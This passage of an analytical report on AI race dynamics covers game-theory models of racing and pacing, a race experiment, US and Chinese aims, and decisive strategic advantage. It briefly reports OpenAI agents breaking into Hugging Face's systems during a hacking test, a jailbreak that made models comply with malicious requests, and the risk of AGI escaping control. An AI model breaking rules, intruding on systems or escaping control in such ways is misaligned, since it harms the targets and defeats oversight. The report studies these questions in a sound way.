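In that model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states, so the state with the higher score is only more likely to win. The size of its advantage depends on a quantity m, which they call decisiveness. At m = 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. At m = 6, a state wins about 65 per cent of the time if its score is 0.1 higher, and 95 per cent of the time if its score is 0.5 higher.

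If luck matters enough, public information becomes safer than private information. States that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are evenly matched and abandon precautions to get ahead. The second effect outweighs the first when a small lead decides the race. When a small lead isn't decisive, cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning too little to justify the risk. In an example with enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer when m is below 6.

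Two cases from the Cold War illustrate the model. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build missiles. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race. These cases were chosen to illustrate the theory, so they don't test it. The missile race also fits the model poorly, because the Air Force was systematically wrong, while states in the model may lack information but don't make systematic errors.

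Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, each state benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. States that don't know their own capability reduce their precautions by up to 45 per cent when enmity is 0.9 and both states contribute equally to overall safety. This version of the model is closer to the AI industry, where several companies develop and test powerful models at the same time.

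### When safer technology leads to more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper, adds a choice about when to deploy. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or deploy either a powerful version of a technology or a weaker, safer one. Safety research can then increase the risk of disaster. Suppose, as an invented example, that two states use the weak version, which has a 2 per cent risk of disaster, because the powerful version's 20 per cent risk deters them. If researchers halve the powerful version's risk and both states switch to it, the risk they run rises from 2 to 10 per cent, even though the technology is safer. Their risk would fall below its original level only if researchers cut the powerful version's risk to under 2 per cent.

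Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It can cancel out a safety improvement only while states are holding back from the riskiest versions. Bitter enemies already hold back less, so safety research is more likely to reduce the overall risk between them.

Their model also suggests that a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. Between bitter enemies, a capable laggard may gamble on an unsafe deployment because it has no other chance of winning, and the risk falls if it catches up. Between moderate rivals in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, the laggard avoids risky technology while it is behind, and the danger comes when it catches up.

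### When companies can choose their pace

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models that year, and they quote this exchange at the start of the first.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can stop developing a technology but can't restart. Developing it further risks a disaster, while using what already exists is safe. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where further development would be too dangerous even for a company whose rival had already stopped. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. But if news of a stop travels slowly enough, one company's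 stopping does little to restrain the other, and both may race until disaster strikes.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) lets the companies change speed whenever they like. Each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. The capability frontier is the leading company's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of alignment research and of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can occur only when the frontier is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both companies' profits. The hazard, or rate at which disasters occur, can increase with the frontier's distance above the threshold.

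A company's profit is exp(αA − βB), which rises with its own capability, A, and falls with its rival's, B. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more if they advance by the same amount.

Suppose that the companies are level and exactly on the safety threshold. If they pace, both advance at speed g, and their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β) a year without any risk. If they discount future profits at a rate r, pacing is worth

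1 / [r − g(α − β)]

times their current profit. If they race, their profits grow faster, at a rate of α − β, but a disaster may end them. A constant hazard λ reduces the value of future profits just as extra discounting would, so racing is worth

1 / [r − (α − β) + λ].

When the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value. Comparing the two expressions shows that pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

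effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

For example, suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed of capability (g = 0.5) and profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both companies race (α − β = 0.10). Racing then adds 5 percentage points a year to growth, so pacing is better for the companies only if the effective hazard is at least 5 per cent a year. That is a high threshold, since a constant hazard of 5 per cent a year means a 39 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. It is so high because the companies in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about the harm to everyone else would be easier to persuade to pace.

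Even if both companies prefer pacing, each has to expect the other to pace too. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses part of its lead as well as some growth, so it gives up α, rather than α − β, for each unit of capability it forgoes. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. With α = 0.30 and β = 0.20, this upper cutoff is 15 per cent a year.

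| Effective hazard per year | Which strategies are stable |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 15% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 15% | Only pacing |

Between 5 and 15 per cent, the companies are in something like the trust dilemma of the previous section, and the threat of a permanent race can hold them to a slower pace. Each company paces as long as the other does, but if either starts racing, both race forever.

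Fiercer competition widens this middle range. If β rises to 0.25 while α stays the same, the lower cutoff falls to 2.5 per cent because companies gain less when they all race. The upper cutoff doesn't move because a company that slows down alone loses as much as before. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because companies that pace can advance more quickly without danger. At g = 0.8, with the original values of α and β, the cutoffs are 2 and 6 per cent.

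A late start can make pacing impossible. In the pacing strategy, a company that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may pause to let its rival and the safety threshold get closer. The leader's existing models remain dangerous during that pause. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, waiting would mean so much lost growth and continued danger that the companies keep racing, even at hazard levels where they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

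### Hidden progress and the value of information

AI companies build and use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which rivals can't see the model. A company can secretly race for the length of the lag and build a lead that remains after its rival finds out and starts racing too. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long the lag is. Between the two cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough.

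How short the lag must be depends heavily on the hazard. With the values used above, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 15 per cent, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about six months if the hazard is 5.5 per cent a year, one year if it is 6 per cent, and nearly six years if it is 10 per cent. A few months of hidden progress would therefore make pacing fail only if the companies barely preferred it to racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator embedded in each company could shorten the lag.

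Armstrong and colleagues, however, find that knowing more about rivals can raise the risk. The results differ because of what players can do with the information. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once, and the team with the highest score wins outright. A team that learns a rival is close behind knows how much safety to give up, but it has no later chance to reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one. Companies in the September model earn profits throughout and can change speed at any time. If each can see the other speed up and respond quickly, neither gains much by speeding up.

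Which result applies to AI therefore depends partly on how much time the rivals have to respond. If the race lasts for years, prompt information can support restraint. In a final sprint, when a few weeks of extra speed could decide the race, a response may come too late, and learning that a rival is level could make both sides more reckless. Inspectors can't easily give regular reports on how fast a company is moving without also revealing how far it has got.

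Transparency doesn't always help, even when companies have time to respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that suspect each other of being irrational and never stopping. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first do harm, because companies then lose little by waiting and each prefers to see its rival stop first. An immediate stop becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

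### How people behave in a simulated race

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online and paired them to play rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and nobody knew in advance when it would end. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their points. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

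Contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions, players whose risk could reach 90 per cent were no more careful than those whose risk could reach only 60 per cent, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The rules may explain why the higher maximum made so little difference. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, one Unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to win, and that move carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, even in the 90 per cent group.

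Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds of choosing it again increased with their lead.

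The imitation result came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be confirmed by another experiment. If it holds, it supports the idea that rivals respond to each other's conduct, which can spread recklessness as easily as restraint. The experiment didn't test how people respond to a shared catastrophe, since a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. Han received funding from the Future of Life Institute.

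### What the models leave out

Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models know the hazard and agree about it, but experts on AI risk do not. With the cutoffs of 5 and 15 per cent, a company that believes the hazard is 3 per cent would race. A rival that believes it is 10 per cent would prefer mutual pacing, but it would race too because it can't expect the first company to pace. One optimistic company could therefore draw a more worried competitor into a race.

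Many of these models also have only two players, while the United States and China each have several companies developing advanced AI. The argument in *Racing to Ruin* for stopping at a common point extends to any number of companies, but only if all of them can see who has stopped, so even one unmonitored developer could make it fail.

The models also leave out domestic politics, treating a government or company as a single decision-maker with a fixed view of the future. A president with two years left in office, or an executive about to sell shares, may care less about what happens later. Fudenberg and Koh show that caring less about the future favours racing when the hazard grows with the distance above the safety threshold, because the worst of the danger then comes late.

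Their safety threshold also keeps rising at the same speed when every company pauses. But in practice, safety researchers often need capable models, both to study and to help with the work. If safety advanced only when capability did, a pause would never let safety catch up. If a pause halved the speed of safety research, the pause would have to last twice as long to close the same gap.

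## The argument for racing and the evidence about China's aims

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, a country that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too. People who want the United States to reach superintelligence first believe that China is sure to race. Their argument has five premises.

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one company or country does.
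2. The rival is trying to get there first, and would use the technology worse or build it less safely.
3. Coming first brings a large and lasting advantage.
4. The leader can keep its lead and turn it into safety or bargaining power.
5. No enforceable agreement will come in time.

If all five premises are true, racing can lower the risk of catastrophe despite its dangers, because holding back would only leave the technology to somebody worse. If any one is false, the argument may fail. For instance, a country that could delay superintelligence for years by holding back might do so even if it completely distrusted its rival. This section examines the first two premises, and later sections cover the other three.

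### Four versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the starkest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expects an intelligence explosion, predicts that the Chinese Communist Party will come to recognise the importance of AGI, and thinks the survival of the free world is at stake. According to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States could "cash in" part of the resulting lead to work on alignment during the intelligence explosion. It could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in this advice, since he now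 runs a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

Rendall and colleagues point out that racing would work only if several other things also went right. China would have to let the United States finish the race without attacking it. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting a safety regime, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. The American government would also have to want such a regime, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

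Dario Amodei's version relies on allies. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually even its adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to compete. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, listed members' obligations, including defending one another, coordinating their safety rules and rejecting AI-powered repression. Democracies would join first, then any country willing to meet the standards, and ideally the whole world.

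Amodei supports regulation despite the race. In the same essay, he calls for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models, with government power to block their release. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he agreed that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed itself down. He proposed using export controls to build a lead, and suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months of that on safety. He added that the plan might not work.

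His company made a more openly political case in May 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) urges the US government to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and describes two futures. In one, the government tightens its chip controls and the democracies extend their lead. In the other, it does too little and Chinese developers nearly catch up. Neither future involves both countries slowing down. Anthropic argues that a close race would make everyone less careful, because companies would hurry their releases and governments would hesitate to regulate.

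Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest over adoption and exports as well as the intelligence of the models. This is hard to reconcile with its warning that 2026 may be a unique opportunity, since a country in a continuing contest can recover from a bad year. Anthropic's answer is that AI increasingly helps to build better AI, so being ahead helps a country get further ahead. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the crackdown it wants on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, because its models are among those being copied.

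The US government talks about the race most bluntly but defines it most loosely. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Rendall and colleagues record that after prominent AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his officials don't agree that the prize is AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and David Sacks said that winning meant a world running on American technology, according to Transformer.

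If the goal is market share, selling chips to China can count as winning. The administration resumed sales of one Nvidia chip, the H20, in 2025, which annoyed the national security experts described in Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. In Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's versions of the argument, these sales give away the lead that the rest of the argument depends on.

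### Tegmark's reply to the entente

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), which calls the entente a "suicide race". He argues that an arms race leaves its winner ahead of the loser, whereas in a suicide race both sides lose if either one finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He also argues that a Western sprint virtually guarantees a Chinese one, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety.

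Tegmark's alternative is to develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, such as finding drugs or preventing road deaths. Governments would set safety standards for it, as they do for medicines and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could show quantitatively that they could control it. He compares this with jet engines, whose makers must demonstrate a failure rate below 0.0001 per cent an hour. He expects the United States and China to adopt such rules separately, because neither government would want a company on its territory to build something that could overthrow it. They could then press the rest of the world to follow.

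Amodei and Tegmark agree that AGI could escape control but disagree about how likely that is. If escape is nearly certain, no country gains by racing, even against a rival that will never stop, because winning is no better than losing. If the chance is 10 per cent, a government might accept it to avoid living under a permanent foreign dictatorship. A reader of Tegmark's essay suggested that the real disagreement was over how losing control compares with lasting authoritarian rule. Tegmark bases his estimate on his knowledge of the research and challenges companies to publish a plan that would prove him wrong.

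Events so far have counted against Tegmark's claim about self-interest. It depends on leaders believing that AGI threatens them, and a White House that considers imminent AGI a distraction has no such reason to stop it. Amodei has moved partway toward Tegmark's position. His 2026 proposal for compulsory testing resembles Tegmark's safety standards, although he would let AGI development continue and still wants the coalition.

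### Would restraint change anything?

The claim that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway is much more convincing for a single company than for all American developers together. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would carry on, and the date of the first superintelligence would probably change little.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a dangerous system is two years of progress beyond today's best American models, and Chinese developers are seven months behind, the average lag that Epoch AI measured. If American developers carry on, the system arrives in 24 months. If they all stop and Chinese developers keep their current pace, it arrives in 31 months. If Chinese developers slow to half that pace once they have caught up and have no better model to learn from, it arrives in 55 months. Stopping American development therefore delays the system by seven months in the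 first case and 31 months in the second.

Anthropic itself provides evidence for the longer delay. It says Chinese developers have stayed close by using American chips, some smuggled and some rented in foreign data centres, and by systematically harvesting the outputs of American models. If so, their progress depends partly on what American companies build. Anthropic concludes that Washington should stop the copying and that American development should continue, but its account also implies that slower American progress would slow Chinese progress, at least for a while. This dependence might not last, because Anthropic also says China has world-class researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy.

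The premise is stronger over a longer period. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, accept that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware eventually. They also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. When many groups decide independently whether something is safe, the least cautious can determine the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. But few of those projects could have afforded the thousands of specialised chips that a leading model needs today, so the survey is weak evidence about the next few years. The case for racing depends on the premise being true now, because a country with decades to spare could use them to work on alignment and diplomacy.

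### Do racers create the race?

How quickly China moves may also depend on what it thinks the United States is doing. Countries have started races out of fear of rivals who were barely competing. During the missile gap scare of the late 1950s, the United States hurried to match a Soviet lead that did not exist. The Soviet Union then spent the 1960s catching up, so the two countries ended up in a real race.

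The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, is a similar case. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, and that fear was reasonable when the project began. By the end of 1944, investigators following the Allied armies had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but the project continued even though the reason for the race was gone. Four years after the war, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own.

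In an example from AI, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer recounts.

Many of the people who warn about China benefit if they are believed. Transformer found that OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and ties every request to it, including the request for looser copyright rules. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. Politicians of both parties have taken up the theme. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, the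 Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, and Altman asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down".

Companies with a stake in AI policy can still be right about it, but they cite Chinese competition in support of opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China falls behind, while Nvidia wants looser ones and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. This suggests that the rivalry alone does little to show which policy is right.

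Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of a race could itself do harm by encouraging people to cut corners on safety and by raising the risk of conflict. Later events fit parts of that warning. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American worries about the misuse of advanced AI in general turned into worries about China in particular in 2021 and 2022, and led to the export controls of October 2022. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which American controls and Chinese retaliation push each other further. When the Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said its opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

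Still, the United States did not create China's ambitions. In 2017, five years before the chip controls, Beijing announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Anthropic notes that China's large programmes to build a domestic chip industry also came before the controls. American pressure may have made Beijing more determined to do without American suppliers. There is less evidence on whether it has also made Beijing want superintelligence.

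### What China says it wants

China's main policy documents don't describe a race to AGI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The plan aims to spread AI through existing industries, most urgently to lift the economy and cope with an ageing population. An article by China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 does say that the country will explore development paths for "general artificial intelligence", but it doesn't commit to any of them. The Chinese term is also closer to "general-purpose AI" and suggests a single historic breakthrough less strongly than the English term does.

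Official conduct mostly matches the documents. Beijing has not pooled the country's chips in one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. There are small signs of a move toward secrecy, such as a Reuters report, cited by Amadori and colleagues, that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

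Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded from such evidence, in a paper that first appeared in 2025, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A 2026 paper he wrote with three colleagues traces how technology companies used this story to win contracts and resist regulation. He disputes that Beijing is racing towards a machine that would let it dominate the world, but he doesn't deny that China competes in AI or would like to lead. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may be years ahead in putting AI to work in factories, ports and hospitals.

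Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in the official plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the goal. The companies' goals are not state policy, and some leading Chinese scientists doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed institute for AGI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both argue that real AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world.

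But Beijing might not need its own plan to build a superintelligence, because the government could take over one that a Chinese company built for commercial reasons. Anthropic makes a version of this argument about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws without human help. It says that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it. On this view, the ambitions of Chinese companies matter as much as those of the state.

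Beijing's apparent lack of interest in the slowdown that American companies proposed in 2026 is limited evidence about its aims. A government racing to superintelligence would refuse, but so would one that wanted AI for its factories and hospitals and saw no reason to let an American company set the pace. China is also behind, so a pause at present levels would preserve the American lead. Its interest in official talks with Washington is similarly ambiguous, since it could reflect worry about AI or a wish to hold back the United States.

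### What spending and capability can't settle

Spending is weak evidence of China's aims. Chinese developers spend far less than American ones. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu AI has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. State support is harder to total. The state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in financing for the AI industry, but this is spread over five years and many kinds of business. Anthropic says that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors.

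Modest spending could mean that China doesn't want to race to AGI, or that it lacks the means. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading existing AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialised data. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology at Stanford, also sees a cultural difference, in that few people in China talk about AGI as a heroic breakthrough by a single laboratory. But executives at top Chinese laboratories say their main constraint is a shortage of chips, which they blame on export controls. With more chips, some of these laboratories might well behave like their American competitors.

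China's AI capability is equally ambiguous evidence of its aims. Chinese models trail American ones by months, and a country could reach that position by racing or by competing commercially while copying the leader. Capability also doesn't show what the Chinese government would do with a superintelligence. Anthropic's paper documents China's capabilities, industrial spending and military use of AI. These are good reasons for concern, but none is direct evidence of a state plan to reach superintelligence first.

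The case that China isn't racing also has weaknesses. Public documents wouldn't reveal a secret military programme, and much of the published doubt comes from a small, overlapping group of authors. The Transformer article draws on the 2026 paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues cite that work. Two of Rendall's co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no race to AGI was under way. These works agree partly because they share authors and evidence, so they shouldn't count as independent findings.

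The public evidence suggests that China is trying hard to lead in using AI and to make its own chips, and that some of its companies want superintelligence, but that its government has not organised a sprint to build it. That could change quickly. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Communist Party would wake up to AGI, which implies that in 2024 it had not done so. If he is right, what prompts this matters a great deal. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared Mythos Preview to a fully automatic Gatling gun and said China was still sharpening swords.

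### Would China use AI worse or build it less safely?

The best-supported claim in the second premise is that China would misuse AI, because it is based on what the Chinese state already does. In Xinjiang, state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control a whole population. The government also uses AI for censorship and has exported surveillance technology to other authoritarian states. Anthropic argues that repression has always been limited by the number of people willing to carry it out, and that more powerful AI could remove this limit.

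A fair comparison must also include the risk that a few Americans would use a superintelligence to seize power at home. Because of this risk, Amodei proposes a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and tighter limits on bulk surveillance. He also says that neither governments nor AI companies can safely have full control of the technology. An American victory would protect people from tyranny only if such limits remained in force afterward.

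The best-known safety comparison of Chinese and American models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. It used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model from May 2025, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In April 2026 an independent assessment found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than leading American models did.

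Chinese companies also disclose less. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations, and none had published tests for help with such weapons. Several release models as open weights, so anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. This practice seems to be declining as Chinese companies keep more of their best models private. CAISI is part of the US government and Anthropic competes with the companies it criticises, but the gap in the jailbreak test is too large for bias to explain easily.

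Chinese law is stricter than Chinese company practice suggests. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. These rules focus on political content, and a model can satisfy them while still giving dangerous help with biology. A government-backed safety framework from September 2024 lists the risk that AI could seek power and escape human control, but its recommendations are voluntary. The United States had no compulsory federal testing when Amodei called for it in June 2026.

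All these comparisons concern misuse more than loss of control. A model that refuses to help a terrorist may still pursue aims its developers didn't intend, and American companies haven't solved that problem. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules meant to restrain them. The jailbreak results are a good reason to worry about what terrorists could do with Chinese models, but they don't show that an American superintelligence would stay under control, especially if its developers built it in a hurry.

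## Whether the first to superintelligence wins everything

The case for racing assumes that coming first brings a large and lasting advantage. In the strongest version of this claim, the first to build superintelligence could rule everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* quotes his definition of it as a level of advantage that makes "complete world domination" possible.

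Dominating a rival is harder than destroying it, because domination also requires preventing retaliation. Whether a technology gives a country enough of an advantage to dominate also depends on what its rivals have. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

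Most advantages are much smaller. A company with the best model can charge more for it and may keep some customers after its competitors catch up, but it can't control those competitors. A military edge can win a war and then disappear. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

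The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that much thinking about AI policy takes a decisive advantage for granted, and proposes testing each route to one separately. The usual route has four steps.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A lead sets off an intelligence explosion | AI can do most AI research, and shortages or harder problems don't stall it |
| The explosion widens the lead | Rivals can't copy, steal or sabotage the leader's work |
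| Capability becomes military and economic power | The leader can turn designs into weapons and industry before its rivals respond |
| Power becomes domination | The leader can overcome nuclear deterrents and keep control of its own AI |

### How a few months could become a large gap

If capability doubles at a steady rate and the follower is on the same path, some months behind, the leader's capability is 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times the follower's.

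| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |

The leader's advantage takes time to grow. Suppose each developer's capability doubles every four months until its AI can take over AI research, and then doubles every month. When the leader reaches that point, it is 2.8 times as capable as a follower six months behind. Six months later, when the follower reaches the same point, the leader is 64 times as capable as the follower.

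If the fast period lasts only three months, perhaps because chips run short, the gap peaks at about 13 and stays there for three months. The follower then goes through its own fast period, and the gap falls back to 2.8. An intelligence explosion that ends early would therefore give the leader only a brief advantage, unless it used that time to do something its rivals couldn't undo.

Nobody knows how large a gap in capability would be decisive. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would be enough to dominate rivals one step behind. An AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15, but not rivals at level 29. If capability doubles with each level, a gap of 15 levels is a roughly 33,000-fold difference in capability. A gap that large would require a 15-month lead if capability doubles every month, or a five-year lead if it doubles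 every four months.

A lead in AI capability also doesn't give a country a proportional lead in power. A country whose AI does research 64 times as fast can't launch 64 times as many warships, because its shipyards and steelworks don't speed up by the same amount. But a small difference in capability could matter greatly if it let the leader break into military networks that the follower couldn't defend.

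### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

To dominate China or the United States, a rival would have to overcome that country's nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks no AI, including a superintelligence, is likely to make this possible. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even a huge AI-driven economic boom wouldn't let the leader in AI safely conquer a much poorer nuclear state.

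Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

The leader could escape this situation by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. It would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores and hit them all at once. The operation would have thousands of steps, and nobody could fully rehearse it. If the rival has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per weapon, there is about a one-in-ten risk that at least one survives. A cyberattack might disable many weapons together,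 but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary and thinks states could isolate their nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks.

The other way out is a nearly perfect defence. Fearon argues that attackers could defeat such a defence with decoys and with missiles that change course at random. They could also smuggle bombs into the country, as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences.

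Fearon concedes that his argument would fail if an AI could control the minds of the people in charge of the weapons, but he considers this fanciful. Rendall and colleagues are less confident that anyone can know the limits of what a superintelligence could do. They suggest that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They add that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

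Fearon's chapter answers that if an AI could do anything physics allows, no policy could protect against it. Racing for such powers would also make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

Another limit on Fearon's argument matters more for most of the world. Nuclear weapons protect the vital interests of the states that have them, but he accepts that AI could help an attacker defeat a country that has none, or seize territory that a nuclear power cares less about. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and some have no nuclear ally. The leader in AI could therefore dominate a large part of the world without a decisive strategic advantage.

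### Factories and theft

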